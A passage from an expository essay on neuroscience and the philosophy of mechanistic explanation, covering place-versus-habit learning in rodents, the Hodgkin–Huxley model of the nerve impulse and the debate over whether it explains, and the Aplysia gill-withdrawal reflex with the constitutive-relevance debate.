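Three of the mice then learned new wall patterns, needing about 147 runs for each new pair, compared with 483 for the original pair. Activity in the rest of the corridor hardly changed. Like the late-fed rats, the mice quickly used what they had learned earlier under other conditions. The researchers also lengthened the corridor on some runs. On near runs, the cells that normally fired just before the near spot kept firing through the whole extra stretch. On far runs, the activity soon jumped to the pattern for the approach to the far spot, then jumped back when the near spot came into view. The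 activity is more like a turnstile, which stays in one state until its next input, than a map drawn to scale, which is why Sun and colleagues describe it as a state machine.

The researchers also trained several kinds of artificial neural network to predict what a mouse would see next. Some predicted very accurately but never developed separate patterns for the two kinds of run, so only recordings could show that the mice had them.

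The experiment does not settle Tolman's disagreement with Hull about reward, because the mice received water throughout. Sun and colleagues say that a further experiment, with new sights in place of rewards, would be needed to find out whether such states can form without reward. Bingman objects that a mouse could probably learn this task without an intact hippocampus, and that running along a straight corridor is very different from the navigation for which an animal would need a map. The hippocampus might register the state of the task while other parts of the brain control the licking.

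Recording alone cannot answer that objection, but stimulation can partly answer it. In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues reported using light to activate small groups of place cells in mice running through a virtual corridor. When they activated cells that normally fired at the rewarded place, the mice tended to behave as if they were there. The cells therefore help guide behaviour, at least in that task. Together, these findings support Tolman's claim that as an animal learns its surroundings, its brain forms something more organised than a set of turns, and that this affects what the animal does. They give less support to the word "map", since what the brain forms also includes rewards and stages of a task, and can stretch distances.

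Rats also turned out to form the habits Hull had proposed. In the 1940s, Tolman's laboratory and its critics used a cross-shaped maze to test whether rats learn places or turns more readily. Goodman relates that the answer depended on the amount of training, the visual surroundings and other conditions. In one version, the rat always starts from the north arm during training and finds food in the west arm, so "turn right" and "go to that place" produce the same run. To tell them apart, the experimenter then starts the rat from the south arm. A rat that has learned the turn goes east, while a rat that has learned the place goes west.

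In 1996 Mark Packard and James McGaugh combined this test with local anaesthetic. After a week of training, most of their rats went to the place where they had found food, and numbing the hippocampus abolished that preference. After another week, most rats repeated the turn they had learned. When the experimenters then numbed part of the striatum, a region that Goodman's review links to such habits, the rats went to the place again. They still remembered where the food was, although their ordinary behaviour no longer showed it. Throughout the second week of training they had made the same right turn to the same food, while control of that turn passed from the hippocampus to the striatum.

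## The squid axon: when equations explain

In *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) gave an equation for the nerve impulse. Like Hull's equation for habit, it contains quantities that nobody had observed and constants fitted to data, but it worked far better than Hull's. Over the next fifty years, other researchers found many of the parts that it seems to describe. Philosophers still disagree about whether it explained the impulse before those parts were found.

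### Holding the voltage still

The giant axon of the squid is a nerve fibre about half a millimetre thick, wide enough for a wire to run down the inside. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley first pushed an electrode into one shortly before the Second World War. As Huxley (2002) recalls, the interior was about 45 thousandths of a volt (45 mV) negative at rest and about 40 mV positive at the peak of an impulse. The usual theory was that the membrane briefly lets every ion through, but that would only bring the voltage to about zero, not to +40 mV.

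An impulse is hard to analyse because its causes form a loop, in which the voltage across the membrane affects how easily ions cross it and the ions that cross change the voltage. The voltage clamp breaks this loop. An amplifier compares the membrane voltage with a value the experimenter has chosen and supplies whatever current will hold it there. This current balances the current carried by the ions, so recording it also measures the ionic current. In Woodward's terms, the clamp is an intervention because it fixes the voltage regardless of the ion flow.

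George Marmont developed an early clamp in Kenneth Cole's laboratory just after the war. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* reports that Hodgkin, visiting in 1948, noticed a delay at the start of the recordings that did not fit Huxley's earlier calculations. Hodgkin and Huxley suspected that slow electronics caused the delay and built their own clamp. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025) reports that they then did all the experiments they needed in about a month in the summer of 1949.

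When they raised the voltage and held it, current flowed briefly inwards and then outwards for as long as the step lasted. They replaced the sodium in the sea water with choline, which cannot cross the membrane, and the inward current disappeared. The remaining current was potassium leaving the axon, and subtracting it from the original record gave the sodium current. They also lowered the sodium outside until, at the same voltage, sodium flowed out instead of in, but the current still rose and fell over the same time course. The membrane's permeability therefore seemed to depend on the voltage across it and not on the current through it.

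### One impulse

A resting axon has much more sodium outside than inside, and much more potassium inside than outside. Each ion has an equilibrium voltage, at which the electrical force on it balances its tendency to spread out and no net current of that ion flows. The equilibrium voltage for potassium is a little below the resting voltage, and the one for sodium is far above it.

A stimulus raises the voltage by a few millivolts. The sodium conductance, a measure of how readily sodium crosses, rises almost at once. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which raises the sodium conductance further. If the stimulus was weak, more potassium flows out than sodium flows in, and the voltage falls back. Above a threshold, the sodium inflow exceeds the potassium outflow, and the voltage rises rapidly towards sodium's equilibrium.

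The same rise in voltage has two slower effects, which bring it down again. The sodium conductance falls even while the voltage is high, a process called inactivation, and the potassium conductance rises. Potassium flows out, and the voltage drops to slightly below its resting value. For some milliseconds afterwards, the potassium conductance stays high and the inactivation persists, so a second stimulus has little or no effect. Meanwhile, current inside the axon has spread to the next stretch of membrane and raised its voltage past the threshold, so the impulse travels along the axon.

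### The equation

Hodgkin and Huxley wrote the total current through a patch of membrane as the sum of four currents:

*I* = *C* × d*V*/d*t* + *G*K × *n*⁴ × (*V* − *V*K) + *G*Na × *m*³*h* × (*V* − *V*Na) + *G*L × (*V* − *V*L)

*V* is the voltage measured from rest. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor. The others are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak current, mostly of chloride. *G*K and *G*Na are the membrane's maximum conductances for potassium and sodium, *G*L is the constant leak conductance, and each bracket is the difference between *V* and an equilibrium voltage. In a patch where the voltage is uniform, *I* is zero once the stimulus has ended, so the three ionic currents determine how fast the voltage changes.

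The variables *n*, *m* and *h* lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of each maximum is in use. As the voltage rises, *m* rises quickly and turns the sodium conductance on, *h* falls more slowly and turns it off, and *n* rises slowly and turns the potassium conductance on. All three obey the same kind of equation:

d*n*/d*t* = α × (1 − *n*) − β × *n*

Here α and β are rates that depend only on the voltage at that moment. Hodgkin and Huxley offered a physical picture in which potassium can cross the membrane only where four charged particles are all in a certain position. In this picture, *n* is the proportion of particles in that position, α is the rate at which the others move into it, and β is the rate at which particles move out of it.

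Hodgkin and Huxley used a fourth power because the potassium conductance rises after a delay but falls without one. This is what would happen if four particles all had to be in place before any potassium could cross, since the flow would start only when the last arrived and stop as soon as one left. To fit the curves, they held the voltage at a dozen levels and found the α and β that best matched the record at each. With the voltage 63 mV above rest, for example, α was 0.524 and β was 0.064 per millisecond, so *n* settled at α/(α + β), or 0.89, compared with 0.32 at rest. Because of the fourth power, this less than threefold rise in *n* multiplies the conductance by 64. They then looked for simple formulas that gave α and β at any voltage. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the delay better, but they did not think it worth the extra complication.

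### Predicting impulses from records without any

A clamped axon cannot fire, because its voltage cannot change. So all the constants came from records without impulses, and Hodgkin and Huxley did not adjust them afterwards. To find the speed of an impulse, they had to guess it and work through the equation step by step. The calculated voltage returned to rest only if the guess was right; otherwise it grew towards plus or minus infinity.

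| | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the impulse | 18.8 m/s | 21.2 m/s |
| Rise in voltage needed to fire | about 6 mV | about 8 mV |
| Peak conductance (thousandths of a mho per cm²) | 31 to 53 | about 40 |

The equation also accounted for an effect that had not been used to fit it. If a current holds the inside of an axon more negative than usual, the axon often fires when the current stops, although nothing has excited it. According to the equation, *n* falls and *h* rises while the current flows, and both take time to recover. When the voltage returns to its resting value, less potassium leaves than usual and more sodium enters, which is enough to set off an impulse.

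The calculated potassium conductance, however, rose too early, which made the peak of the impulse too sharp. The equation also gave too large an exchange of potassium ions, and Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for that. It doesn't include anything to pump the ions back, so the axon's ion gradients would slowly run down, as they do in an isolated axon.

Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of the equations was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had tentatively imagined for the changes in permeability. Equations of a very different form could probably have fitted the clamp records and predicted the impulse just as well. They also concluded that permeability changes of the kind they had measured were "a sufficient explanation" of a wide range of phenomena. These conclusions are compatible because the permeability changes can explain the phenomena even if the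 mechanism behind the changes is unknown.

The clamp records could at least rule out some mechanisms. Hodgkin and Huxley had begun with the idea that negatively charged carriers ferry sodium across the membrane. A rise in voltage would then have driven the carriers inwards, producing a large outward current before they delivered any sodium. The records showed no such current, so Hodgkin and Huxley gave up that version. They still thought that something charged had to move and that its movement should produce a small current, at most a few per cent of the sodium current, but they tried to record it and failed.

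### Finding the parts

The 1952 papers never mention ion channels. Catacuzzeno and colleagues recount that when Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong presented work on channels at a biophysics meeting in 1966, the chairman announced that nobody could use the word "channel". After they objected, he allowed it as long as it did not imply any mechanism.

Evidence for a mechanism accumulated anyway. Tetrodotoxin, a poison from certain fish, blocked the sodium current and left the potassium current alone, while another chemical did the reverse, so the two ions had separate routes. Armstrong put a molecule with a long tail inside the axon and found that the potassium current started and then died away, much as the sodium current does naturally. He suggested that the molecule plugged the open potassium pore, and that the sodium pore had its own plug on a tether. Protein-cutting enzymes inside the axon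 stopped the sodium current from dying away, as if they had cut the tether. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann pressed a fine glass pipette against a frog muscle fibre and recorded the current through single channels, which jumped between fixed levels as the channels opened and shut. Those channels respond to a chemical rather than to voltage, but recordings from single voltage-sensitive channels followed.

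In the 1970s other groups recorded the small current that Hodgkin and Huxley had looked for, and in the squid axon it was about 2% of the peak sodium current. In 1984 Masaharu Noda and colleagues worked out the sequence of a sodium channel, which has four similar domains, each with a segment full of positive charges. When experimenters replaced some of these charges, the channel became less sensitive to voltage. X-ray structures came in the 2000s, though the first was misleading. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini (2022) explain in *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* that making the crystals had probably pulled that channel's voltage sensors out of place. Later structures agreed much better with the experiments on working channels.

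| Physical picture in 1952 | Later findings |
|---|---|
| Sodium and potassium have separate conductances | They have separate channels |
| Four particles control the potassium path | The channel has four subunits, each with a voltage sensor |
| Three particles open the sodium path and one blocks it | Three of the four domains do most of the opening; the fourth affects inactivation, and a loop between the third and fourth does the blocking |
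| Negative charges move inwards | Positive charges move outwards |
| Each particle has two positions and moves independently | Each sensor moves in several steps, and the four cooperate in the last one |
| About six charges move to open a sodium path | At least twelve do |

Catacuzzeno and Franciolini call the numbers four and three a remarkable prediction. The four looks partly like luck, since Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen it over a fifth or sixth power to save trouble. The extra delay they could not fit probably comes from the several steps each sensor takes, not from additional sensors. The direction of charge movement shows why Hodgkin and Huxley's warning was right. Negative charge moving in has the same electrical effect as positive charge moving out, so no one could tell them apart from a clamp record.

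### Did the equation explain the impulse?

In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver (2006) says that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations did not explain the action potential when they were published in 1952. He compares them to Ptolemy's model of the heavens, which predicts where the planets will appear but doesn't explain why they move. Craver ranks models in two ways. The first is by how much of the mechanism they include, from a purely phenomenal model (a black box), through sketches, which have gaps, to an ideally complete description. The second is by how well the evidence supports the parts they describe. A how-possibly model describes parts that could produce the behaviour, whether or not they exist. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers correctly, but they do not explain how people multiply. A how-actually model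 describes the parts that do produce the behaviour.

In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver made this a requirement, which philosophers call model-to-mechanism mapping. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the mathematical relations between variables must correspond to causal relations between those things. They used the 1952 equation as an example of a model that predicts well without explaining.

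Only some of the terms in the equations meet the requirement. The voltage, the membrane's capacity to store charge, the ionic currents and the two conductances corresponded to things that Hodgkin and Huxley had measured and could change separately. The variables *n*, *m* and *h* did not correspond to anything that anyone had identified. But the calculated impulse depends on them only through the conductances, so any other formula that gave the same conductances at every voltage and moment would produce the same impulse.

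This is why the comparison with Ptolemy seems wrong for the impulse, though fair for the permeability changes. The equations for *n*, *m* and *h* redescribe the clamp records. The impulse, however, follows from several measured processes acting on one another, and doesn't redescribe anything that went into the equation.

In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014), the philosopher Arnon Levy points out that Craver relies on Hodgkin and Huxley's warning but passes over the sentence that follows it. Levy argues that the equation leaves out molecular detail on purpose, to show how the behaviour of a whole cell results from many small events. The number of channels supports his argument. One estimate puts 330 sodium channels on each square micrometre of squid axon. At that density, the axon for which Hodgkin and Huxley calculated the impulse's speed would have about half a million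 channels in a ring a thousandth of a millimetre long. Each channel opens and shuts abruptly and at random, but their combined effect, which drives the voltage, is smooth and nearly free of chance.

It is less clear how much of this picture Hodgkin and Huxley had. They detected no gating current and inferred that active sites must be sparse, with many sodium ions crossing at each, but they could not show that a site was either open or shut. Levy's reading fits the equation as physiologists now understand it somewhat better than it fits the evidence available in 1952.

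Woodward has also defended the equation as an explanation of the impulse, because it can be used to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. Craver uses the same standard, and holds that deeper explanations can answer more such questions. The 1952 equation did well by that measure. It predicts that the voltage will stay high for longer if something reduces the potassium conductance, and in 1957 Ichiji Tasaki and Susumu Hagiwara obtained impulses with a long plateau by putting into the axon a chemical that blocks the potassium current. But the equation cannot predict that a protein-cutting enzyme will abolish inactivation. Setting *h* to 1 imitates that result, but someone has to see the result first to know to do this. Hodgkin and Huxley's own word, "sufficient", seems justified for the explanation of the impulse, though Craver's word "sketch" is accurate for the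 explanation of the permeability changes.

### How much detail

Even if the channels improved the explanation, it doesn't follow that more detail is always better. Craver denies holding that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. In 2006 he conceded that an ideally complete description would be too unwieldy for prediction and would enlighten nobody. Craver and Kaplan have since specified that explanations improve with more *relevant* detail, and that relevance depends on the contrast being explained. To explain why an axon fired instead of staying at rest, one needs the conductances and the stimulus. The tethered plug is relevant to explaining why the sodium conductance falls during a long step in voltage while the potassium conductance stays up.

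This works well for the squid, but the plug has parts of its own, including three water-repelling amino acids without which it fails to hold. These parts make a difference to inactivation, which makes a difference to the impulse, so under the rule they seem to belong in the explanation of the impulse after all. One can reply that they matter only through the conductance and add nothing once it is known. This is a good reply, but Levy uses the same argument to defend leaving the channels out.

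Defenders of minimal models go further and hold that some explanations work because of what they omit. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss a model of fluids in which identical particles hop between points on a grid. No real fluid is like that, yet the model flows as real fluids do. They argue that the model explains a real fluid's flow when one also shows that nearly all the differences between the two don't affect how it flows. Mazviita Chirimuuta's main example is a calculation that divides a nerve cell's response by the combined activity of its neighbours. Very different brain circuits perform this calculation, and she argues that one can explain why by showing how it helps process information, without mapping it onto any one set of parts.

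The nerve impulse has a minimal model too. In 1961 Richard FitzHugh noticed that *V* and *m* change quickly, while *n* and *h* change slowly and nearly in step. He replaced the four variables with two, one for fast excitation and one for slow recovery. The simplified model still has a threshold and a refractory period, and it still fires when an inhibiting current ends. It explains better than the 1952 equation why so many excitable cells with different channels behave alike. But it doesn't include sodium, so it can't predict what choline would do to an axon.

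Laura Franklin-Hall (2016) makes a different complaint in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*. She argues that mechanists have promised a rule that separates good models from bad ones but have not supplied it. She compares the textbook account of how a neuron releases transmitter at one end after transmitter reaches the other with three poor accounts. The first includes a vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the signal but does nothing. The second divides the cell into four chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. The third follows every atom. All three describe organised parts that change in a regular way and connect the input to the output.

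Interventions rule out the vibration as an explanation, as they do the click of the turnstile's lever, but they don't rule out the chunks, because each chunk does affect the next. The chunks fail as an explanation because we can learn hardly anything from them about what would happen under other conditions, such as a change in the sea water.

The atoms are harder to exclude, because an account of every atom would answer all such questions. But experiments can sometimes justify a coarser description. Franklin-Hall mentions that Craver prefers "depolarization" to "influx of sodium" in describing what happens at the end of the axon, and there is evidence for that choice. Bernard Katz and Ricardo Miledi blocked the sodium channels with tetrodotoxin and raised the voltage with an electrode, and the nerve ending still released its transmitter. The source of the voltage made no difference, so an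 account of the release can leave it out. Franklin-Hall's complaint still applies where finer details do make a difference, as the charges on a voltage sensor do, because there this test can't be used to decide where to stop. Hodgkin and Huxley hardly faced the choice, because conductance was the finest detail they could measure.

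## The sea slug's reflex: which parts belong to the mechanism

The squid axon is a single nerve fibre, and nearly everything Hodgkin and Huxley measured in it was related to the impulse. An animal's behaviour usually involves many cells, but most of the animal's parts have nothing to do with it, so anyone explaining the behaviour has to decide which parts to include. Philosophers call this the problem of constitutive relevance. A part is constitutively relevant to a behaviour if it belongs to the mechanism for that behaviour, rather than just being present while the behaviour happens.

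The sea slug *Aplysia californica* is a good animal for this problem because its central nervous system has only about 20,000 neurons, some of them nearly a millimetre across, and experimenters can recognise many of the same cells from one slug to the next. Eric Kandel and his colleagues studied one of its defensive reflexes, work for which he shared the Nobel Prize in 2000. The slug breathes through a gill in a cavity on its back, and water leaves the cavity through a fleshy spout called the siphon. When something touches the siphon, the slug pulls in both the siphon and the gill.

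### From the touch to the gill

A touch excites the endings of sensory neurons in the siphon's skin. Their cell bodies are in the abdominal ganglion, a cluster of neurons. Kandel's group identified about two dozen of these sensory neurons there, along with six motor neurons that move the gill. When a sensory neuron fires, it releases transmitter onto the motor neurons and briefly raises their voltage. If enough of these small rises add up, the motor neurons fire and the gill contracts. The sensory neurons also act through interneurons, which connect other neurons and may excite or inhibit them.

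Researchers gathered the evidence for these steps with electrodes in single cells. If an experimenter passes current into a large motor neuron called L7, the gill contracts without any touch. If she keeps L7 silent during a touch, the gill still withdraws, but less, because the other motor neurons fire. To check that the sensory neurons act directly on the motor neurons, the researchers bathed the ganglion in sea water with extra calcium and magnesium, which makes neurons harder to fire and so tends to silence the interneurons. The motor neurons still responded.

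### Habituation

If harmless touches keep coming, the slug responds less and less, which psychologists call habituation. Kandel's group reported in 1970 that the withdrawal shrank to roughly a third of its original size after ten or fifteen touches and recovered with rest.

The motor neuron's voltage now rose less each time a sensory neuron fired. The researchers ruled out a loss of response in the skin, because the sensory neurons kept firing, and tiredness in the muscle, because passing current into a motor neuron still made the gill contract as strongly as before.

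It was still unclear which side of the synapse had changed. Neurons release transmitter in packets of roughly equal size, and researchers can estimate the number of packets from the random variation in the response. In 1974 Vincent Castellucci and Kandel found that the number fell during habituation while the effect of each packet stayed the same, which meant that the sensory neuron was releasing less transmitter and the motor neuron was as sensitive as before. For years researchers favoured the explanation that less calcium entered the sensory neuron's endings, but work from Thomas Abrams's laboratory in 2002 suggests that individual release sites switch off.

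Ten touches a day for four days weaken the reflex for up to three weeks. About 90% of the sensory neurons tested in untrained slugs had a detectable effect on L7, compared with only about 30% in slugs with this longer-lasting habituation.

### Sensitisation

A shock to the tail has the opposite effect, so the next touch on the siphon produces a larger withdrawal. This effect, called sensitisation, lasts for minutes or perhaps an hour after one shock. Between 1976 and 1989 Kandel's group tested a chain of steps that could produce it.

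| Proposed step | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The shock releases serotonin near the sensory neurons | A poison that depletes serotonin weakens sensitisation |
| Serotonin raises the level of cyclic AMP, a small messenger molecule, inside the sensory neuron | Injecting cyclic AMP into the sensory neuron strengthens its synapse |
| Cyclic AMP activates an enzyme, protein kinase A | Injecting the active part of the enzyme also strengthens the synapse; injecting an inhibitor blocks serotonin's effect |
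| The enzyme's action closes certain potassium channels | Single channels close when experimenters apply serotonin or cyclic AMP |
| Each impulse lasts longer, so more calcium enters and more transmitter leaves | Lengthening the impulse artificially increases the release |

The chain turned out to be incomplete. Once a synapse has habituated, a longer impulse does little to restore it, and much of the recovery depends on a different enzyme, protein kinase C.

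Repeated shocks over several days can sensitise a slug for more than a week, but only if the sensory neuron makes new proteins. In 1986 the group grew a sensory neuron and a motor neuron together in a dish. One pulse of serotonin strengthened their synapse for minutes, and five pulses strengthened it for at least a day. A drug that blocks protein synthesis prevented the day-long change but not the brief one. In 1990 Pramod Dash, Binyamin Hochner and Kandel got the same result with DNA fragments that block CREB, a protein that switches genes on, by binding to it. Craig Bailey and Mary Chen counted the sensory neurons' contacts under the microscope and found about 1,300 per cell in untrained slugs, 2,700 after long-term sensitisation and 850 after long-term habituation.

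As with the turnstile, which parts belong to the mechanism depends on the behaviour being explained. The serotonin released by a shock is part of the mechanism of sensitisation, but an unshocked slug can withdraw its gill without it.

### Craver's test

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test he called mutual manipulability, based on experiments that neuroscientists already do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the test, a part is a component of a mechanism if it meets three conditions. The part must lie within the system, some intervention on it must change the behaviour of the whole, and some intervention on the behaviour of the whole must change what the part does.

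Three things in the slug show how the test works: L7, the heart, and a by-product that experimenters create when they stain the ganglion with a dye whose colour varies with the cells' voltage.

| | Does changing it change the withdrawal? | Does touching the siphon change it? |
|---|---|---|
| L7's firing | yes | yes |
| The heartbeat | yes, if it stops | hardly |
| The dye's colour | no | yes |

L7 passes the test, but the heart and the dye do not. The slug can't withdraw its gill unless its heart keeps it alive, but the heart beats much the same whether or not anything touches the siphon. The dye changes colour with every touch, but the gill withdraws just as well without it.

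Craver, Glennan and Povich argue in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021) that the test was only ever a sufficient condition for being a component. A part that fails both halves is irrelevant, but if it passes one half and fails the other, the test leaves the matter open. On this reading, the test does not settle whether the heart and the dye are components, although it seems natural to conclude that they are not.

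In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) object that Craver did use the test to exclude things. In 2007 he argued that the extra blood flow in a person's brain during a mental task is not part of the mechanism, because she could still do the task if someone prevented the increase. The argument about the dye is the same. They have a point, since a test that can only show that something is a part does little to show whether an explanation includes too many parts.

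### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

In 2016, Baumgartner and Gebharter raised a more basic objection in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*. Craver took his idea of an intervention from Woodward, who requires that an intervention on one thing affect another only through the first. So to test whether the reflex changes L7, one would have to change L7 only through the reflex.

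Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that this is impossible. The reflex consists of what L7, the muscle and the other parts do, so nobody can change it without changing at least one of them. Most philosophers in this debate also agree that a whole does not cause its own parts to act, so the reflex can't cause L7 to fire. A touch must therefore be a common cause that changes the reflex and its parts along separate paths. Their example is *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Cells at the base of the leaf release potassium, lose pressure and collapse. The touch causes both the folding and the release of potassium, so nobody can learn anything about the potassium by using touch to change the folding. They also read Craver as saying that a part must pass the test to be a component, which would mean that no mechanism has any components.

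One can avoid the problem by saying that parts and wholes do cause each other, as the philosopher Bert Leuridan does, but few have followed him. Woodward loosened his definition in 2011 to allow for such cases. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the looser definition again allows causation between wholes and parts, and they prevent this by requiring that a cause be able to change before its effect does. The test is then consistent, but passing it proves little, because the data would be the same if a touch separately caused the folding and the potassium release and neither was part of the other.

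They treat the obstacle as evidence. Suppose researchers keep finding new ways to make the leaf fold, and every one also changes something in those cells. If the folding and the changes in the cells were merely two effects of a common cause, someone should eventually find a way to change the folding alone. If no one does, the best explanation is that the folding consists of what the cells do. This conclusion is always provisional, because the next experiment might change the folding without changing the cells.

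Baumgartner and Casini defend a developed version, the No De-Coupling theory. On this account, a component belongs to a smallest set of parts such that every cause of the behaviour also changes at least one part in the set. This must remain true however many more causes anyone discovers. The theory would presumably exclude the heart, since touches that make the gill withdraw don't change the heartbeat.

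Which parts belong to the mechanism seems to depend on how one describes the behaviour. If the behaviour is just the contraction of the gill, the gill muscle may form a smallest set by itself, because whatever makes the gill contract changes the muscle. The sensory neurons would then not belong to the mechanism. They do belong if the behaviour is the whole course of events from touch to contraction, which is what Kandel's group wanted to explain.

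### Between the touch and the withdrawal

Craver and colleagues accept in their 2021 paper that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its own parts, and deny that neuroscientists ever try to. What an experimenter does is start a process and see how it ends. In the slug, the process starts with a touch and ends with a withdrawn gill. They replace the old test with four conditions, which together are enough to show that a part is a component:

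- If someone blocks the part and then starts the process, the end result changes or fails to appear.
- If someone activates the part directly, the end result appears.
- When the process starts and runs to its end, the part is active.
- The part's activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all these experiments.

The last condition prevents us from mistaking what a part can do for what it does in the behaviour being explained. Their example is a touch-sensitive neuron in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes this neuron fire faster. Stimulating the neuron strongly enough kills it, but no amount of brushing will. Similarly, forcing L7 to fire much faster than any touch makes it fire would not show what it does in the reflex.

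L7 meets the first three conditions, and it meets the fourth if the current makes it fire at rates that a touch also produces. According to Craver and colleagues, the experiments establish that the part lies causally between the start and the end, much like a mediator in Pearl's sense. They don't claim that every component will meet the conditions. Their main exception is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting that holds the axle of the pedals. Without it, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle. They count it as a component even though pedalling doesn't change it and nobody can drive the bicycle by activating it.

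This reopens the question of whether the heart is part of the mechanism, since it supports the reflex much as the bracket supports the ride. Baumgartner and Casini argue that if the bracket is a component, it is hard to exclude gravity, the temperature and the friction of the road. The old test could at least require a component to be part of the bicycle, but the 2021 account drops that requirement and describes only a process with a start and an end. It therefore gives no clear reason to exclude the slug's heart, or even the warmth of the sea.

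They also argue that a part can pass all four conditions without ever carrying the effect. Imagine a neuron in three slugs:

- In one, the neuron fires all the time, and the gill withdraws only if this neuron and another both fire. Silencing it prevents the withdrawal.
- In another, the neuron can move the gill by itself, but a touch doesn't reach it.
- In the last, a touch excites the neuron, but the gill responds only to the other one.

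An experimenter who ran one test on each of the three slugs would call the neuron part of the mechanism, even though touch doesn't move the gill through that neuron in any of them. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by testing the whole route under the same conditions, with other routes held fixed. This matters for *Aplysia* because the evidence comes from intact animals, partly dissected ones, isolated ganglia and pairs of cells in a dish.

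Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that the revision avoids the charge of incoherence, but argues that it does so by reducing constitution to causal mediation. If so, the power of mechanistic explanations comes from good methods for tracing complicated causes, not from a special relation between parts and wholes. Kistler (2025) tries to keep both causation and constitution. He proposes building a separate causal model for each candidate part, then using information about where and when things happen to merge these into a model that also includes constitution. Aizawa, in *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, a comment on Kistler, asks whether the 2021 account is meant to describe what scientists do or only to give sufficient conditions.

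This disagreement makes little practical difference for L7, because everyone would do the same experiments and conclude that touches move the gill partly through L7. The disagreement matters more for standing conditions such as the heart, where Craver's older idea of a background condition still seems the most sensible. The heart does not help to explain why the gill withdraws after a touch and stays out without one, because it beats in both cases.

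### Where the mechanism stops

A mechanism need not end at the edge of a cell or an organ. Kaiser notes in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* that the mechanism of muscle contraction includes transmitter molecules outside the muscle fibre, and that the way a gecko sticks to a wall involves things outside the gecko. She also rejects the idea that a mechanism is a cluster of parts that interact strongly with one another and weakly with everything else. The strengths of interactions are hard to compare, and the idea fails to exclude background conditions and by-products that contribute nothing to the behaviour.

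William Bechtel concludes that scientists impose the boundaries, and that mechanisms in nature have no sharp boundaries. Kaiser sets out the realist reply that scientists choose which behaviour to study, but once they have specified it well enough, the facts determine which parts are relevant. "The gill-withdrawal reflex" turned out to be less well specified than it sounds. Slugs also pull in their gills spontaneously, as part of a pumping movement that flushes the cavity. In 1970 Bertram Peretz reported that the gill withdraws from touches on the gill itself, and habituates to them, even after the central nervous system has been removed.

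In 1989 Dejan Zecevic, Lawrence Cohen and colleagues used voltage-sensitive dye and an array of light detectors to record from much of the abdominal ganglion at once. They found that a light touch on the siphon set off impulses in hundreds of neurons, while the usual circuit diagram shows only a few dozen. In 1994 Jian-young Wu, Cohen and Chun Falk reported that many of the same neurons were also active during spontaneous movements. They suggested that the ganglion might work as one large distributed network, with no separate circuit for each behaviour.

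The recordings alone don't show that all these neurons belong to the mechanism. They show that a touch changes the neurons, which meets only half of Craver's test. The dye used in the recordings meets that half too, because a touch changes its colour, but it isn't part of the mechanism. Some of the neurons may control the siphon, the heart or the next pumping movement, and others may have no effect on the gill. To find out which ones belong to the mechanism, researchers would have to silence and activate them, separately and in combination.

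Other experiments did include interventions, and their results are harder to reconcile with the simple circuit. In 1992 Louis-Eric Trudeau and Castellucci used sea water rich in calcium and magnesium to suppress the interneurons, and the motor neurons' response to a touch or a shock to the siphon nerve fell by roughly three quarters. Most of the excitation was therefore reaching the motor neurons indirectly. In 1997 several groups, one of which included Kandel, reported that the well-known sensory neurons are not very sensitive to light touch. Other sensory neurons, unidentified at the time, respond sooner and to weaker touches. Hickie, Cohen and Balaban estimated in the same year that the famous synapse contributes only slightly to the reflex.

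That synapse does weaken and strengthen in the ways Kandel's group described, and their account of how this happens is among the best-supported in neuroscience. But it explains only how one connection changes with experience, and textbooks often present it as an explanation of the whole reflex. How much of the change in behaviour comes from this synapse, rather than from interneurons and unidentified sensory neurons, depends on the strength of the touch and on the preparation.

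### Where the memory is

In 2014 Shanping Chen, David Glanzman and colleagues tested whether the slug's long-term memory of the shocks consists of the extra contacts that Bailey and Chen had counted. They grew sensory and motor neurons together in a dish, used serotonin to make them form new contacts, and then reversed the change with drugs. The number of contacts returned to about its original level, but those that remained were a mixture of old and new. They also sensitised living slugs and then abolished the sensitisation with drugs. A few more shocks, too few to produce lasting sensitisation in an untrained slug, brought it back.

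The slugs that had lost their sensitisation behaved like untrained ones when touched, but they responded differently to further shocks. If a state is what remains of the past and affects later behaviour, these slugs were in a different state from untrained ones. As far as the researchers could measure, synaptic strength did not account for the difference. Glanzman suggested that the cell nucleus stores part of the memory through lasting changes in gene activity.

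In 2018 his group reported injecting untrained slugs with RNA from the nervous systems of sensitised ones. A day later, the recipients kept their siphons withdrawn for about 40 seconds after a touch, compared with about 5 seconds for slugs given RNA from unshocked donors. A drug that blocks the chemical marking of DNA prevented the effect.

This is weaker evidence about where memory is stored than it may seem. The groups were small, and sensitisation is a general increase in responsiveness, not a memory of any particular event. The RNA would have much the same effect if it only made sensory neurons easier to excite, as it did in a dish. The return of sensitisation is better evidence that something outlasts the synaptic change, though it doesn't show that this is in the nucleus. The new contacts could still make a sensitised slug withdraw its gill further, even if they don't preserve the effect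 of the shocks from one week to the next.

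## Monkeys judging motion: predicting a choice and producing it

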